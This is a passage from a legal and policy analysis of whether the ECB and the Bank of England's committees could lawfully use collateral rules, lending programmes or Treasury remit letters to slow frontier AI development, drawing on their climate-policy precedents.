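The factor has so far applied to little of the collateral that banks pledge. Corporate bonds make up less than 2% of pledged collateral and corporate loans 29%, according to Green Central Banking's *ECB expands its climate factor to shield the EU from climate-related shocks* (2026). Even if every pledged corporate bond received the maximum cut, the total value of collateral would fall by less than 0.1%. Including all the loans would raise that ceiling to roughly 1.5%. The true figure will be lower, since the extension covers only some loans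 and most assets will not receive the maximum cut. ESG Today's *ECB Expands Application of Climate Risk Factors in Collateral Framework* reported that the ECB acknowledged the immediate effect on banks would be limited.

The ECB did not mention the secondary objective in either announcement. It presented the factor purely as protection in case new climate policies, technological change, litigation or shifts in consumer behaviour reduced the value of collateral. Lending to banks is one of its main tools for keeping prices stable, so it treats protecting itself against losses on those loans as part of monetary policy.

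In 2022, the ECB planned two other changes to its collateral rules. It would limit how much of each bank's collateral could come from high-carbon companies, citing financial risk. It would also require companies covered by the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive to comply with it before banks could pledge their debt. Aubrechtová and colleagues tied the second measure to both objectives, because better data help the Eurosystem measure its own risks and also support EU environmental policy.

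### What the secondary objective added

Marguerite O'Connell and György Várhelyi explain the legal reasoning behind these choices in a section of the staff paper. They start from the ECB's original reason for adopting its bond purchases and collateral rules, which was to keep prices stable. The measures had to keep serving that purpose after any climate amendment, and the legal basis stayed the same.

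The European Climate Law, adopted in June 2021, binds the EU to reach climate neutrality by 2050. Because the law affects "every conceivable aspect of economic policy", O'Connell and Várhelyi counted it among the general economic policies that the ECB must support. They thought the ECB could use this secondary objective to choose between options that served price stability equally well, but not to redesign its bond purchases or collateral rules to pursue a Paris-aligned path as an end in itself.

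This is more cautious than the view of Ioannidis and colleagues, who thought it plausible that the ECB could base a measure on the secondary objective alone. The ECB has not tested that view with its climate measures. Without the secondary objective, it could still have adopted the climate factor and the collateral limits, and probably much of the tilt, but the preference for green bonds would have been much harder to defend. For AI, the climate measures therefore support treating some borrowers less favourably where they pose a financial risk to the central bank, but give much less support to doing so because politicians want an industry to slow down.

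### ClientEarth v National Bank of Belgium

On 13 April 2021 ClientEarth sued the National Bank of Belgium in Brussels. It was the first case against a central bank over alleged climate failings, according to Freshfields' *ClientEarth withdraws lawsuit against the Belgian National Bank*. The National Bank was one of six central banks that bought corporate bonds for the ECB's programme. ClientEarth argued that the ECB's 2016 decision to set up the programme was invalid because the ECB had not assessed the climate effects of buying the bonds. It asked the court to refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice and, if the decision proved invalid, to order the National Bank to stop buying bonds under the programme.

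ClientEarth relied on a 1993 Belgian law that lets environmental groups ask a court to stop breaches of environmental law. The court dismissed the claim on 1 December 2021, for reasons set out in Linklaters' *Does the ECB’s quantitative easing programme fuel climate change?*. The court held that Article 127 was not an environmental law. It accepted that Article 11 of the same treaty, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies, was an environmental law, but held that it was too general for a private party to enforce directly. The court also found that the purchases harmed the environment only indirectly, by helping polluting companies obtain finance, and that the 1993 law did not cover indirect harm.

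ClientEarth said it had lost on procedural grounds, whereas the law firm Linklaters read the judgment as a rejection on the merits. Both are partly right. The court examined the substance of the claim, but only as far as a special procedure for environmental law required, and it did not refer the ECB's decision to the Court of Justice. When it appealed in January 2022, ClientEarth complained in *Why we’re going back to Court against the Belgian National Bank* (2022) that a key question, whether the bond programme was legally valid, remained unanswered.

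That question is still open. ClientEarth withdrew its appeal on 29 November 2022, saying the tilt had corrected the illegality it alleged. It also claimed its case had forced the ECB to confront the issue. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but the ECB had begun its strategy review 15 months before ClientEarth sued.

ClientEarth wanted the ECB to do more, so the case would not have shown how a court would treat a company that objected to worse terms. A measure to slow AI would probably prompt that kind of challenge. The company would have to satisfy the rules on who may sue, but it would not need to show environmental harm and could argue unequal treatment.

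### Too political or too timid

Critics argue that the ECB followed the lead of the European Council, the EU's heads of government. The European Council endorsed climate neutrality by 2050 in December 2019, and the ECB began its review the next month. The treaties had contained environmental aims since the 1990s, so the ECB could have acted on them much earlier. Critics see the same pattern in the euro crisis and the pandemic, when the ECB intervened after political leaders had committed themselves. They also ask why it chose climate over social policy or technology, which rank no lower in the treaties.

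In a July 2022 letter to the European Parliament, ECB president Christine Lagarde wrote that the bank was acting "in conjunction with the policies decided by other policymakers" (ECB, 2022). This is a good legal defence given the ECB's supporting role, and the bank published its action plan after the EU had adopted the Climate Law. But it doesn't explain why the ECB chose climate, and picking one political priority from many is a political choice even if the bank makes no policy. The ECB would face the same complaint if it took up slowing AI soon after a summit of leaders had called for it.

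De Boer and van 't Klooster criticised the ECB from the other side on Verfassungsblog. They pointed out that the ECB had used price stability to justify both its earlier claim that it was required to buy fossil fuel companies' bonds and its later decision to take climate into account. Because price stability can support opposite decisions, it explains little about either. They argued that openly invoking the secondary objective would let people debate what kinds of economic activity monetary policy should support. But price stability gave the ECB firmer legal ground, which was a practical reason not to invoke the secondary objective.

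Campaigners object more to the weakness of the measures than to their legal basis. ClientEarth wanted the ECB to exclude companies that were expanding fossil fuel production. Green Central Banking reported a similar criticism of the climate factor from Clarisse Murphy of the campaign group Reclaim Finance. It also noted that the Bank of England already refuses bonds from coal-mining companies as collateral.

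### Why climate was easier to justify

Several things that helped the ECB act on climate would be missing or weaker for AI. The most important was the Climate Law, which was binding and set a clear goal and date. Because of it, the ECB did not have to decide how fast the economy should cut emissions, and the law was so broad that it was easy to call a general economic policy. The ECB also had to keep to the legislators' timetable. Its staff accepted that it could not apply the reporting directive before the EU had enacted it, and delays to the directive pushed the ECB's own disclosure rule back to 2026.

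The treaties also give climate policy explicit backing that slowing AI lacks. They name environmental protection among the EU's aims, and Article 11 requires the ECB to take it into account even when pursuing price stability.

The ECB could also cite a plausible financial risk, which came partly from climate policy itself. A higher carbon price, for example, can reduce the value of a steelmaker's bonds, which gives a central bank a reason to lend less against them by applying a larger haircut. A law limiting the training of frontier AI models could likewise make loans to AI developers riskier and justify a larger haircut. But legislators would already have ordered the slowdown, and the haircut could be no larger than the risk justified.

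Finally, the ECB could measure what it wanted to encourage. Companies report emissions in tonnes, outside auditors can check the figures, and the EU had already defined climate benchmarks that the ECB used to guide its scores. A steelmaker with a poor score could improve it by cutting emissions while still selling steel. There is no equally settled measure of how much a company contributes to the pace of frontier AI, and a developer could improve a similar score only by doing less of the work its investors fund.

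## Do the EU's own AI policies give the ECB anything to slow?

The ECB could act on climate because legislators had already decided in the Climate Law how the economy should change. They have not decided to slow AI. In late 2026 the EU is trying to get more AI built and used in Europe, and it regulates the safety of AI models without limiting how fast companies develop them. If the ECB took its secondary objective literally, it would have more reason to help AI companies than to slow them.

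### More AI, with safety rules

In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Part of the money is for gigafactories, very large computing centres for training the most advanced models. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed in April and aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) links the Commission's AI initiatives to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which presented AI as Europe's last chance to rejoin the international technology race. In September 2026 ECB president Christine Lagarde called the €30 billion for gigafactories a good start, according to Eunews' *Lagarde warns of an AI "bubble"* (2026).

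This programme probably counts as general economic policy, because the Commission combines subsidies for a few computing centres with measures to spread AI through other sectors and raise productivity. The subsidies alone would look like help for one industry. The Commission's Competitiveness Compass of January 2025 lists gigafactories and AI adoption among its flagship actions. The ECB welcomed the Compass and those actions in April 2025, in the part of its reply to Parliament on the secondary objective. It thereby endorsed a programme that includes building more AI, although it didn't mention AI there.

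The EU's main AI safety law is the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Companies that offer general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

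None of these duties limits how fast AI can be developed. The Act generally exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and its first article lists promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI as one of its purposes. In 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Omnibus, that postponed some of the Act's duties, chiefly those for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The delay barely affects frontier training, but it suggests that legislators wanted to ease the burden on AI businesses.

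The AI Act can also reasonably be called economic policy. It rests partly on the treaty's internal-market article, and internal-market rules qualify under the broad reading of Article 127. The ECB could support the Act by accepting a developer's bonds as collateral only if the developer complied with it, much as the ECB planned to do with the EU's reporting directive. It could use the Act's computing threshold to decide which developers to cover, which would spare it from defining frontier AI itself. But the Act doesn't limit how fast a compliant developer can move.

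Another treaty rule, Article 7, requires the EU to keep its policies consistent with one another. Ioannidis and colleagues concluded that the ECB should at least check that its monetary policy does not undermine general economic policies that serve the EU's aims. A collateral rule that made AI finance more expensive in order to slow AI would be hard to defend on that test while the Commission was paying for gigafactories.

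### What Lagarde and Parliament have asked for

Lagarde has argued repeatedly for faster progress on AI. Her Bratislava speech, *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), was subtitled "Europe's moment to act", and Eunews (2025) quoted her saying "we must remove all obstacles" to the transformation. At a hearing of Parliament's economic committee in September 2026, she cited an ECB estimate that widespread adoption could add 0.3% to 0.4% to GDP each year for a decade. She also said uncertainty about AI's effects was no excuse for inaction.

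Two weeks earlier, in a Vienna speech that the ECB published as *A new age of capital* (2026), Lagarde had presented AI as a matter of sovereignty. The United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing power and Europe 5%, according to Stan's *Lagarde* (2026). If European hospitals, railways and payment systems came to depend on American models, she argued, losing access would hit every sector at once, and the threat of that could be used in talks on tariffs or digital taxes. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη χρειάζεται δική της υποδομή AI, λέει η Κριστίν Λαγκάρντ* (2026) reports that she proposed building models "good enough" for most tasks and running them on European infrastructure.

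Her speeches show that the ECB feels competent to discuss AI policy on adoption, productivity and investment, but not on the dangers of particular models. The speeches don't bind the Governing Council, and she has no authority to set EU economic policy.

Lagarde has also given reasons for caution. At the September hearing she warned that a sharp reassessment of AI companies' prospects or ability to sustain their debts might cause market corrections that spread to the euro area. In a Frankfurt speech reported in American Banker's *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*, she cited an analysis that found 23% to 29% of jobs in European countries highly exposed to automation by AI. She doubted that Europe could go through massive job reallocation without a major backlash.

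The worry about jobs could support a case for a slower pace, because full employment and social progress are among the EU's aims. But that worry concerns how quickly employers adopt AI, and adoption could continue for years with existing models even if frontier training stopped. Lagarde's answer was investment to help Europe adopt AI without damaging its social model. When she described the ECB's task at the hearing, she said it would study AI's effects to keep prices stable, and did not appeal to the secondary objective.

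Parliament has not asked the ECB to slow AI either. Its February 2025 resolution, *European Central Bank* (European Parliament, 2025), called the secondary objectives "indeterminate" and asked the ECB to explain each year how it interprets them. It also invited the ECB to review its policies to make sure they promoted EU competitiveness. The ECB answered that it already considered growth and competitiveness when choosing between two versions of its instruments that would serve price stability equally well.

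The European Parliament's resolution of February 2026, also titled *European Central Bank*, does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a remark in the preamble that falling prices can be a benign consequence of technological progress. The resolution passed by 443 votes to 71, with 117 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The economic committee had covered AI separately a few months earlier in its *Report on the impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector* (European Parliament, 2025). A member who wanted next year's resolution to ask for slower AI would have to reverse the 2025 request on competitiveness and get around the 2026 call for the ECB to stay apolitical.

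Lagarde's complaints about American borrowing come closer to an argument for making AI credit more expensive. In Vienna she said that American technology companies needed so much money that they were also borrowing in Europe, which raised costs for other borrowers. Their debts also push up long-term interest rates in the United States, and European rates tend to follow. Știrile ProTV's *Șefa BCE avertizează*, a Romanian report on the speech, quotes her conclusion that Europe would pay for part of the boom through its own borrowing costs.

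Someone could use this to argue for treating American AI bonds less favourably so that European companies could borrow more cheaply, though Lagarde did not propose such a rule. It would fit the EU's competitiveness policy better than a general slowdown would. But its purpose would be to speed up European AI, and targeting American borrowers would be hard to reconcile with the open-market principle and equal treatment.

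### If EU leaders asked for a slower pace

Suppose that after a serious accident the European Council adopts conclusions asking developers to slow the training of frontier models until independent evaluators can show that the models are controllable. EU leaders normally decide by consensus, so all 27 would have to accept the text, including those whose countries hope to host gigafactories.

The conclusions would carry political weight. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union, the European Council defines the EU's general political directions and priorities, which should help guide the ECB. But the same article bars the European Council from legislating, so the conclusions would not oblige any company to slow down. They would also not specify how much slower training should be or what counts as controllable, so they would probably be too vague for the ECB to support.

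It would also matter why the leaders wanted a slowdown. If they feared that a model might escape control or help someone build a weapon, their policy would look like a public safety or security measure, and the treaties leave national security to the member states. If they feared mass unemployment, the policy would fit much more easily under the economic and social aims that Article 127 refers to. A safety rule could still count as economic policy if the EU adopted it under its internal-market law, as it did with the AI Act. But the ECB would still face the objection that a rule for a handful of frontier developers is too specialised to be a general policy.

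The leaders would also have to say what happened to the investment programme. If they left it in place, the ECB would face one EU policy to build computing centres for training advanced models and another to slow that training. Choosing between them would draw the ECB into politics. But the two policies need not conflict entirely, because Europe could pause the most advanced training and still spread existing models through its economy. "Good enough" models running on European infrastructure would not have to be at the frontier. The ECB's position would be easier if the leaders spelled this out.

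The EU could build a firmer basis for ECB action in stages. The Council could first add an AI slowdown to its non-binding economic policy guidelines. Parliament and the Council could then amend the AI Act to limit training, or the EU could join an international agreement that did so. Climate policy followed roughly this order, and the ECB waited for the binding law before publishing its climate action plan. On AI, conclusions alone would give the ECB little more than a reason to start studying the question.

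### Which instruments would reach AI companies?

Even if the EU had a clear policy for the ECB to support, the ECB would need an instrument that affected the borrowers that policy targeted. It could adjust its monetary operations to support a slowdown, but it could not tax AI companies or license their data centres.

The Eurosystem cannot tilt its bond purchases away from AI for now, because it has stopped buying bonds. The ECB has said it may use such tools again if interest rates fall close to their lower limit or if its policy stops reaching the economy properly.

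The ECB could more easily lower the value it assigns to AI companies' bonds as collateral. The Eurosystem's general rules allow banks to pledge euro-denominated bonds from issuers in the United States and a few other advanced economies, provided that the bonds were issued in the European Economic Area and meet its other conditions, including a minimum credit rating. Some of the debt that American technology companies sell in Europe can qualify, but their dollar bonds issued in New York do not. The total can't be large, because banks pledge few corporate bonds of any kind.

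The effect on a developer's borrowing costs would be small. Suppose a bank holds €100 million of a technology company's bonds and can borrow €90 million from the ECB against them. A cut as large as the climate factor's maximum would reduce that by €4.5 million. If replacing the missing collateral cost the bank 0.2% a year, it would lose €9,000 a year, which less than 0.01 percentage points of extra interest on the bonds would cover. If the ECB refused the bonds altogether, the bank would lose €180,000 a year and need an extra 0.18 percentage points. Investors that don't borrow from the ECB, such as pension funds, would have no direct reason to ask for higher interest.

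A developer could avoid even this cost by borrowing in dollars or selling shares, so the measure might well fail the proportionality test. A court might reasonably ask how slightly raising the cost of a small part of an American company's debt would slow training in the United States.

Banks pledge far more corporate loans than bonds, but only loans to euro-area borrowers are eligible. A larger discount on loans for AI computing would therefore affect data centres built by European companies or the European subsidiaries of American ones. Lagarde told Parliament that AI-related financing already accounted for about a quarter of the growth in corporate lending. Much of that presumably pays for European firms to adopt AI or build infrastructure. The ECB would make credit more expensive for projects the EU wants, while most frontier training continued elsewhere.

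A financial-risk justification would be easier to defend. The 2026 resolution stressed high quality requirements for collateral, and the ECB could cite the danger that AI debt could suddenly lose value. But the discount would then have to depend on the risk of loss, as the climate factor does, rather than on the pace of AI development.

The ECB could also use the terms on which it lends to banks. Its targeted long-term loans, known as TLTROs, offered banks cheap funding if they lent enough to households and companies. The ECB excluded mortgages from the lending that counted, and in a future programme it could also exclude loans to frontier AI developers. This would impose no new obligation on banks, which could still make the loans with other money. But the ECB would first need a monetary reason to offer cheap funding, and banks had repaid the last of the earlier loans by the end of 2024.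 Frontier developers also mostly don't borrow from euro area banks, so withholding this subsidy would probably do little to slow them.

### Article 20

Article 20 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks appears to offer a way around these limits. It allows the Governing Council, by two-thirds of the votes cast, to adopt other operational methods of monetary control as it sees fit. One such method might be a ceiling on bank lending, which France's central bank used into the 1980s to restrain money growth. In principle, a ceiling on loans to AI developers would have a stronger effect than a collateral discount.

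A ceiling on lending to one industry would be hard to justify under Article 20, which covers only methods of monetary control, because it would mainly decide who gets credit. The Governing Council must also respect Article 2 of the Statute, which repeats the objectives and the open-market principle of Article 127, so Article 20 gives the ECB a wider choice of instruments but no new purpose for using them.

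The ECB also could not impose the ceiling alone. Article 20 requires the Council of the EU to define the scope of any method that would place obligations on third parties, such as commercial banks. The Council would act on a proposal from the Commission or a recommendation from the ECB, after consulting Parliament. This would be a new legal act. Ministers prepared to pass it could instead ask the Commission to propose limits on frontier training in the AI Act, and those limits would also cover developers that never borrow from a European bank.

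## How far does a remit letter bind the Bank of England and the PRA?

Each year the UK Treasury tells two committees of the Bank of England, the MPC and the FPC, which economic policies to support, and this has legal effect. No EU institution can do the same for the ECB. The Treasury has less influence over the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks and insurers. A third committee, the Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC), runs the PRA.

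The rules for all three committees are in the *Bank of England Act 1998*. Under it, the Treasury may "specify" what the government's economic policy is, and each committee must accept that as the policy its secondary objective refers to. The Treasury may also make recommendations, which a committee can decline, but the Treasury can't use a remit letter to give a direction.

| | MPC | FPC | PRC (for the PRA) |
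|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Price stability; subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy | Contributing to financial stability; subject to that, supporting the government's economic policy | Safety and soundness of firms, and protection of insurance policyholders; then competition, and growth and competitiveness |
| What the Treasury may specify | What price stability means and what the economic policy is | What the economic policy is | Nothing |
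| What it may only recommend | The Act provides for no recommendations | How to understand and pursue the objectives, and what to have regard to | Aspects of economic policy to have regard to |
| How often it must write | Every 12 months | Every calendar year | Once in each Parliament |
| How the committee must answer | The Act requires no answer | In writing, on each recommendation, with reasons if it declines | The same, within 12 months, with yearly updates |
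| What the committee can do | Set interest rates, buy and sell bonds | Direct regulators to use measures the Treasury has prescribed; make recommendations to anyone | Make rules and set capital requirements for banks and insurers |

### The MPC has to accept the Treasury's definition

Section 11 of the Act sets out the MPC's two objectives, and section 12 lets the Treasury specify by notice what they mean. HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) describes the duty to do so at least once in each 12-month period beginning on 1 June. The Treasury must publish the notice and lay it before Parliament, but MPs do not vote on it.

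In *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025), Michael Salib and Mesha Ghazaleh, who work at the Bank but wrote in a personal capacity, describe remit letters as "not directly binding" because they lack the status of legislation. Still, a letter can change what the Act requires. If the Treasury raised the inflation target from 2% to 3%, the MPC would have to aim for 3%, because section 11 obliges it to maintain price stability, which the Treasury defines. Similarly, if the Treasury specified that its economic policy included cheaper energy, the MPC could not exclude that aim from the policy on the grounds that it was a mistake.

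However, the MPC only has to "support" the government's economic policy. When Parliament debated the bill in 1997, the Conservative opposition proposed the stronger word "pursue". The government refused, arguing that only a government can pursue its own policy. The MPC therefore decides how to support that policy. After the Treasury added net zero to the remit in 2021, the chancellor told a House of Lords committee that he had given the Bank no guidance on how to implement the change.

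The Bank sometimes does more than the Act requires. When inflation moves too far from the target, the governor writes an open letter to explain why, and the chancellor may reply that the MPC is bringing it back too quickly or too slowly. This exchange has no basis in statute, but the Treasury has provided for it in remit letters since the MPC began, and the Bank complies.

### How far the MPC may go in supporting the government

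The phrase "subject to that", like the wording of Article 127, leaves open whether the MPC may act on the secondary objective alone. The chancellor's original proposal in May 1997 used "without prejudice", the phrase in the ECB's treaty. The government's drafting office lists both phrases as potentially vague. In 1999 a House of Lords committee asked the chancellor to state definitively what "subject to that" meant, but he never did.

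On a narrow reading, the government's policy affects only how the MPC pursues price stability. Alistair Darling, then a Treasury minister, seemed to have this reading in mind when he told MPs that after a violent economic shock the committee would consider growth and employment in deciding how quickly to return inflation to target. Salib and Ghazaleh prefer a broader reading, under which the MPC may act to support the government even when price stability alone would not justify it. They argue that Parliament would have written a duty to "have regard" to the policy if it had wanted one. It could also have said that the secondary objective applied only while the Bank was pursuing the primary one, as it later did for the PRA's competition objective.

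Salib and Ghazaleh set three limits on the broader reading. The policy must be economic, and not exclusively a matter of, say, foreign policy. The MPC must use the instruments of monetary policy, and its support for the policy must not put price stability at risk. They also cite the ECB's lawyers, who reached a similar conclusion about Article 127, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Section 11 would be easier to use for slowing AI than Article 127 in two respects. It refers to "the economic policy" of the government, so the MPC would not have to decide whether a restriction on a few developers was "general" enough. It also contains no open-market principle. But the Treasury would still have to present slowing AI as economic policy, which would be difficult if its only reason was public safety.

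The MPC's use of forward guidance shows how it can support the government. In August 2013, to help growth and employment, the committee said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The guidance would lapse if the MPC thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months, if people's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored, or if the FPC judged that low rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain. The policy served employment, which the Act names. Interest rates affect the whole economy, so a rate high enough to deter AI companies from borrowing would also deter other borrowers.

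### The FPC has to answer

The FPC's objectives are in section 9C of the Act. Under section 9D the Treasury specifies the economic policy that the committee must support, as it does for the MPC. Section 9E adds a power to make recommendations on four subjects:

- what the FPC should regard as relevant to the Bank's financial stability objective;
- the committee's responsibility for achieving that objective;
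- its responsibility for supporting the government's economic policy;
- other matters to which it should have regard.

The FPC must reply in writing to each Treasury recommendation, saying what it has done, what it intends to do, or why it does not intend to follow it. The Act sets no deadline for the reply. The Treasury must publish its own notice and the committee's reply, including any refusal.

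The Treasury specifies the government's economic policy and makes recommendations in the same document. Rachel Reeves's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee* (2025), the November 2025 edition, specifies the policy in part A and mostly makes recommendations in the later parts. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), which Reeves's successor John Healey sent on 28 October 2026, begins the same way. The legal effect of a sentence therefore depends on where it appears. If a chancellor included slowing AI in part A, it would become part of the policy that the FPC must support where stability allows. If it appeared only as a recommendation, the FPC could decline it and give reasons.

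The Treasury has also encouraged the FPC to take the broader view of its secondary objective. Since 2020 its letters have said that the FPC can sometimes support government policy independently of its work on stability. The 2025 letter uses the words "largely independently" and recommends that the FPC routinely look for such opportunities. A court would not have to accept the Treasury's reading of the Act.

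### A limit that protects growth

Under section 9C(4), the FPC may not pursue stability by taking a step that, "in its opinion", would probably do significant harm to the financial sector's ability to support UK growth over the medium or long term.

The limit doesn't stop the FPC from making banks hold more capital if it expects them to lend less for six months and then recover, but it may do so if the FPC expects the change to leave them permanently unable to finance much of British business. The committee makes this judgement itself, so a critic would have to show that its opinion was unlawful, not just that other economists disagreed. The limit also protects the financial sector's capacity to support growth, not any particular borrower. A surcharge on loans to American AI developers might leave British banks just as able to finance British companies.

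Section 9C(4) attaches the limit only to the stability objective, so on a literal reading the limit would not cover a measure that the FPC took purely to support economic policy. In its remit letters, however, the Treasury describes the limit as applying to the committee's functions generally. It would be odd if the FPC could do more damage to growth for its secondary objective than for its main one, especially since the secondary objective expressly includes the government's objectives for growth. An FPC that wanted to slow AI should therefore expect a court to apply the limit to both objectives.

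### Directions and recommendations

The FPC does not set capital requirements for individual banks. To change how banks lend, it usually has to work through the PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

Under section 9H the FPC can direct either regulator to carry out a macroprudential measure, meaning one that protects the financial system as a whole, and the regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. But the FPC can only direct measures that the Treasury has prescribed by order. The Treasury's 2013 order on capital requirements covers lending for residential property, for commercial property, and to other parts of the financial sector. A loan secured on a data-centre building might count as commercial property lending, but an ordinary loan to a company that trains AI models would not fall within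 any of the three categories.

The Treasury could prescribe another sector by order, without a new Act of Parliament. It would have to consult the FPC, and both Houses would normally have to approve the order in draft. In an urgent case the order could take effect at once but would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved it.

Even with such an order, the FPC could not single out one bank, dictate exactly how the regulator should carry out the measure, or require the regulator to do something beyond its own powers. The FPC would also have to review any direction it gave every year.

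The FPC's power to make recommendations is wider. Under section 9Q, it can make them to the PRA and the FCA about any of their functions, without a Treasury order. It can make a recommendation on a "comply or explain" basis, which requires the regulator to act on it or give reasons for not doing so. It can also make recommendations to the Treasury, within the Bank and, under section 9R, to anyone else. An AI developer could ignore a section 9R recommendation, because the Act does not oblige outsiders to respond.

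When the FPC gives a direction or recommendation to a regulator, it must explain why this is proportionate and compatible with its objectives. It must also estimate the costs and benefits unless that is not reasonably practicable. The FPC would struggle to estimate the benefit of a measure to slow AI, because that benefit might be a lower chance of an accident that has never happened.

Suppose the Treasury recommended that the FPC make loans to AI developers more expensive. The FPC could decline and explain why. If it agreed, it could recommend a higher capital requirement to the PRA, which could also decline. A Treasury order would let the FPC issue a direction instead, but the FPC would still have to decide whether to issue one.

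### The reply of December 2025

On 19 December 2025 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2025), replied as FPC chair to the letter Reeves had sent 23 days earlier. He attached an annex that followed the Treasury's headings.

The FPC responded differently to different parts of the letter. Its response merely "notes" the government's economic policy and strategy, which the Act does not require the committee to approve. It agreed with the Treasury's account of why financial stability matters. On the government's priorities for the financial sector, including sustainable finance and home ownership, it promised support subject to its primary objective, and said it would consider how its decisions affected these areas "where practicable". This wording lets the committee accept a recommendation without committing itself to a particular measure.

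Much of the reply lists steps the FPC had already taken. One example is the loosening of its limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income, which should make up no more than 15% of new mortgages. In mid-2025 the FPC recommended that the regulators let individual lenders exceed this share, as long as the total across all lenders stayed consistent with it. By December, nine lenders with about 40% of the mortgage market had received an exemption. The committee presented this as support for the government's aim of wider home ownership, but it had made the change months before the November letter.

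The FPC also reported that it had lowered its benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital, the funding best able to absorb losses, from around 14% to around 13% of risk-weighted assets. The committee gave its own reasons, including better measurement of risk and the reduced systemic importance of some banks. It warned that materially lower requirements could significantly reduce GDP in the long run.

One remit letter led to new work. In November 2024 Reeves asked the FPC to identify ways for the financial sector to do more for growth. The committee published its findings in December 2025, covering investment by pension funds and insurers, finance for fast-growing companies, and obstacles to adopting new technology. This suggests that a chancellor can get the FPC to study a subject. The mortgage and capital changes are weaker evidence that a letter can make it change a rule, since the FPC had already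 been working on both.

The FPC's reply on AI fits its existing objectives. Reeves had asked it to keep considering the risks to financial stability from wide use of AI. The committee answered that it was doing so and pointed to a report it published in April 2025. It also supported efforts to help financial firms adopt AI responsibly.

The Act sets no penalty for an unhelpful answer, but the chancellor can influence the committees through appointments. The chancellor appoints five of the FPC's 13 members, four of the MPC's nine and at least half of the PRC. A chancellor who was unhappy with a committee's answers could replace these members when their terms ended, though only with people who have relevant knowledge or experience.

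### The PRA has no general duty to support the government

The PRA is responsible for individual banks' capital requirements, but Parliament did not give it the secondary objective that the MPC and FPC have. The PRA's objectives come from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Its general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises, and for insurers it must also help protect policyholders. Its secondary objectives are to facilitate effective competition and, since 2023, the growth and international competitiveness of the UK economy.

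As Salib and Ghazaleh point out, the competition objective applies only when the PRA is already acting in a way that advances its main objectives, which concern safety and soundness and policyholders. The PRA could not adopt a rule just because it would increase competition, but among rules that advance those objectives, it can choose the one that is better for competition. The growth and competitiveness objective is also secondary, and would generally give the PRA a reason to be careful about restricting finance for AI.

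Under section 30B of the 1998 Act, the Treasury may recommend aspects of its economic policy to which the PRC should "have regard". The committee must consider them when it decides how to advance the PRA's objectives and how to apply certain regulatory principles. A recommendation to slow AI could not become a new objective for the PRA.

Since August 2023 the PRC has had to answer each recommendation in writing within 12 months, saying what it has done or intends to do, or why it won't act. It must then provide yearly updates unless the Treasury says it doesn't need them. This makes the committee more accountable for its answer, but it still only has to have regard to the policy.

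A PRA official who received a Treasury recommendation to slow AI would therefore have to start by assessing the risk to banks. If loans to AI developers were riskier than their capital requirements implied, the PRA could raise those requirements under its own safety objective, and the Treasury's letter would be one more thing to consider. The letter would not give the PRA a lawful reason to treat safe loans as dangerous.

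### The power to override the MPC

Section 19 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy, after consulting the governor, if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. Unlike a remit letter, these directions are binding. While one is in force, section 11 has no effect, so the Bank has no legal duty to maintain price stability or support the government's economic policy.

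The Treasury would have to give the direction by formal order and lay the order before Parliament. The order would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved it. Even with approval, it could last no more than three months. Section 19 does not specify whether the Treasury could then make another order.

No government has used the power. During the debates on the bill, a Treasury minister said the Gulf War might have met the test because of its effect on oil supplies, but Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have. When a House of Lords committee asked about the power in 2021, Bailey said suspending price stability would be a "catastrophic mistake".

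Salib and Ghazaleh expect that courts would be reluctant to overrule the Treasury, because the Act's test is whether the Treasury itself is satisfied that the circumstances are extreme. A chancellor might be able to meet that test if AI had already caused an economic crisis. Meeting it would be much harder if the economy were growing normally and the concern was that a future model might escape human control.

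The power is also limited to monetary policy, so the Treasury could not use it to make the FPC or the PRA raise capital requirements on AI loans. A separate power in section 4 of the Bank of England Act 1946 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on other matters.

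## What happened when ministers wrote non-financial goals into remit letters?

Since 2021, chancellors have used remit letters to promote action on climate change, wider home ownership and the safe adoption of AI. The climate letter had the clearest effect, because the Bank changed which companies' bonds it bought and gave the letter as its reason. On home ownership and AI, chancellors mostly encouraged work that the Bank's committees had already begun.

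### The climate letter of March 2021

On 3 March 2021 Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, added the transition to a net zero economy to the MPC's remit. A net zero economy puts no more greenhouse gas into the atmosphere than it removes. He included the transition in the government's plans for both structural reform and the financial system, which made it part of the economic policy that the MPC had to support.

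The Bank of England replied the same day with a short statement, *MPC Remit statement and letter and FPC Remit letter* (2021). It promised to adjust its Corporate Bond Purchase Scheme to account for companies' climate impact, and aimed to be ready by the last quarter of the year. The speed of the reply suggests that officials had already discussed the change, so the letter may have authorised an existing plan. Either way, the Bank treated the letter as its authority. When it announced the new rules that November in *Asset Purchase Facility (APF)* (2021), it said it was acting in line with the remit.

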